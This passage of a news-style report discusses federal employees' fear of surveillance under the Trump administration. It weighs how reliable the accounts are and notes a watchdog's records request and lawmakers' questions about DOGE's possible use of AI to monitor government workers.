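The rest of the investigation dealt mostly with fear of surveillance, and AI had no clear role in it. A senior official at the Department of Veterans Affairs warned employees by email that someone was secretly recording virtual meetings. The department did not answer the reporters' request for comment. Some State Department employees used white noise machines or ran a tap in a breakroom in case there were hidden microphones. A department spokesperson denied that it monitored employees for loyalty.

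Many of the sources had responded to appeals in Crooked Media's newsletter, so worried employees with a low opinion of Trump were probably overrepresented. Two dozen accounts can show that the fear changed how some employees behaved at work, but not how common it was in a workforce of more than two million. A manager's warning can change behavior even if the software does not exist.

On 11 April American Oversight (2025), a watchdog group, said it had asked several agencies for records on the use of AI to monitor government employees, citing Reuters. Later that month 48 Democratic lawmakers wrote to Russell Vought, the White House budget director, with ten questions about DOGE's use of AI, including which models it used and who had access to the data. The administration had not acknowledged the letter by 1 May, according to Larkin. DOGE closed on schedule on 4 July 2026, but if the EPA did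 buy or build a monitoring tool, its contracts and software records would be the best place to find evidence of it.
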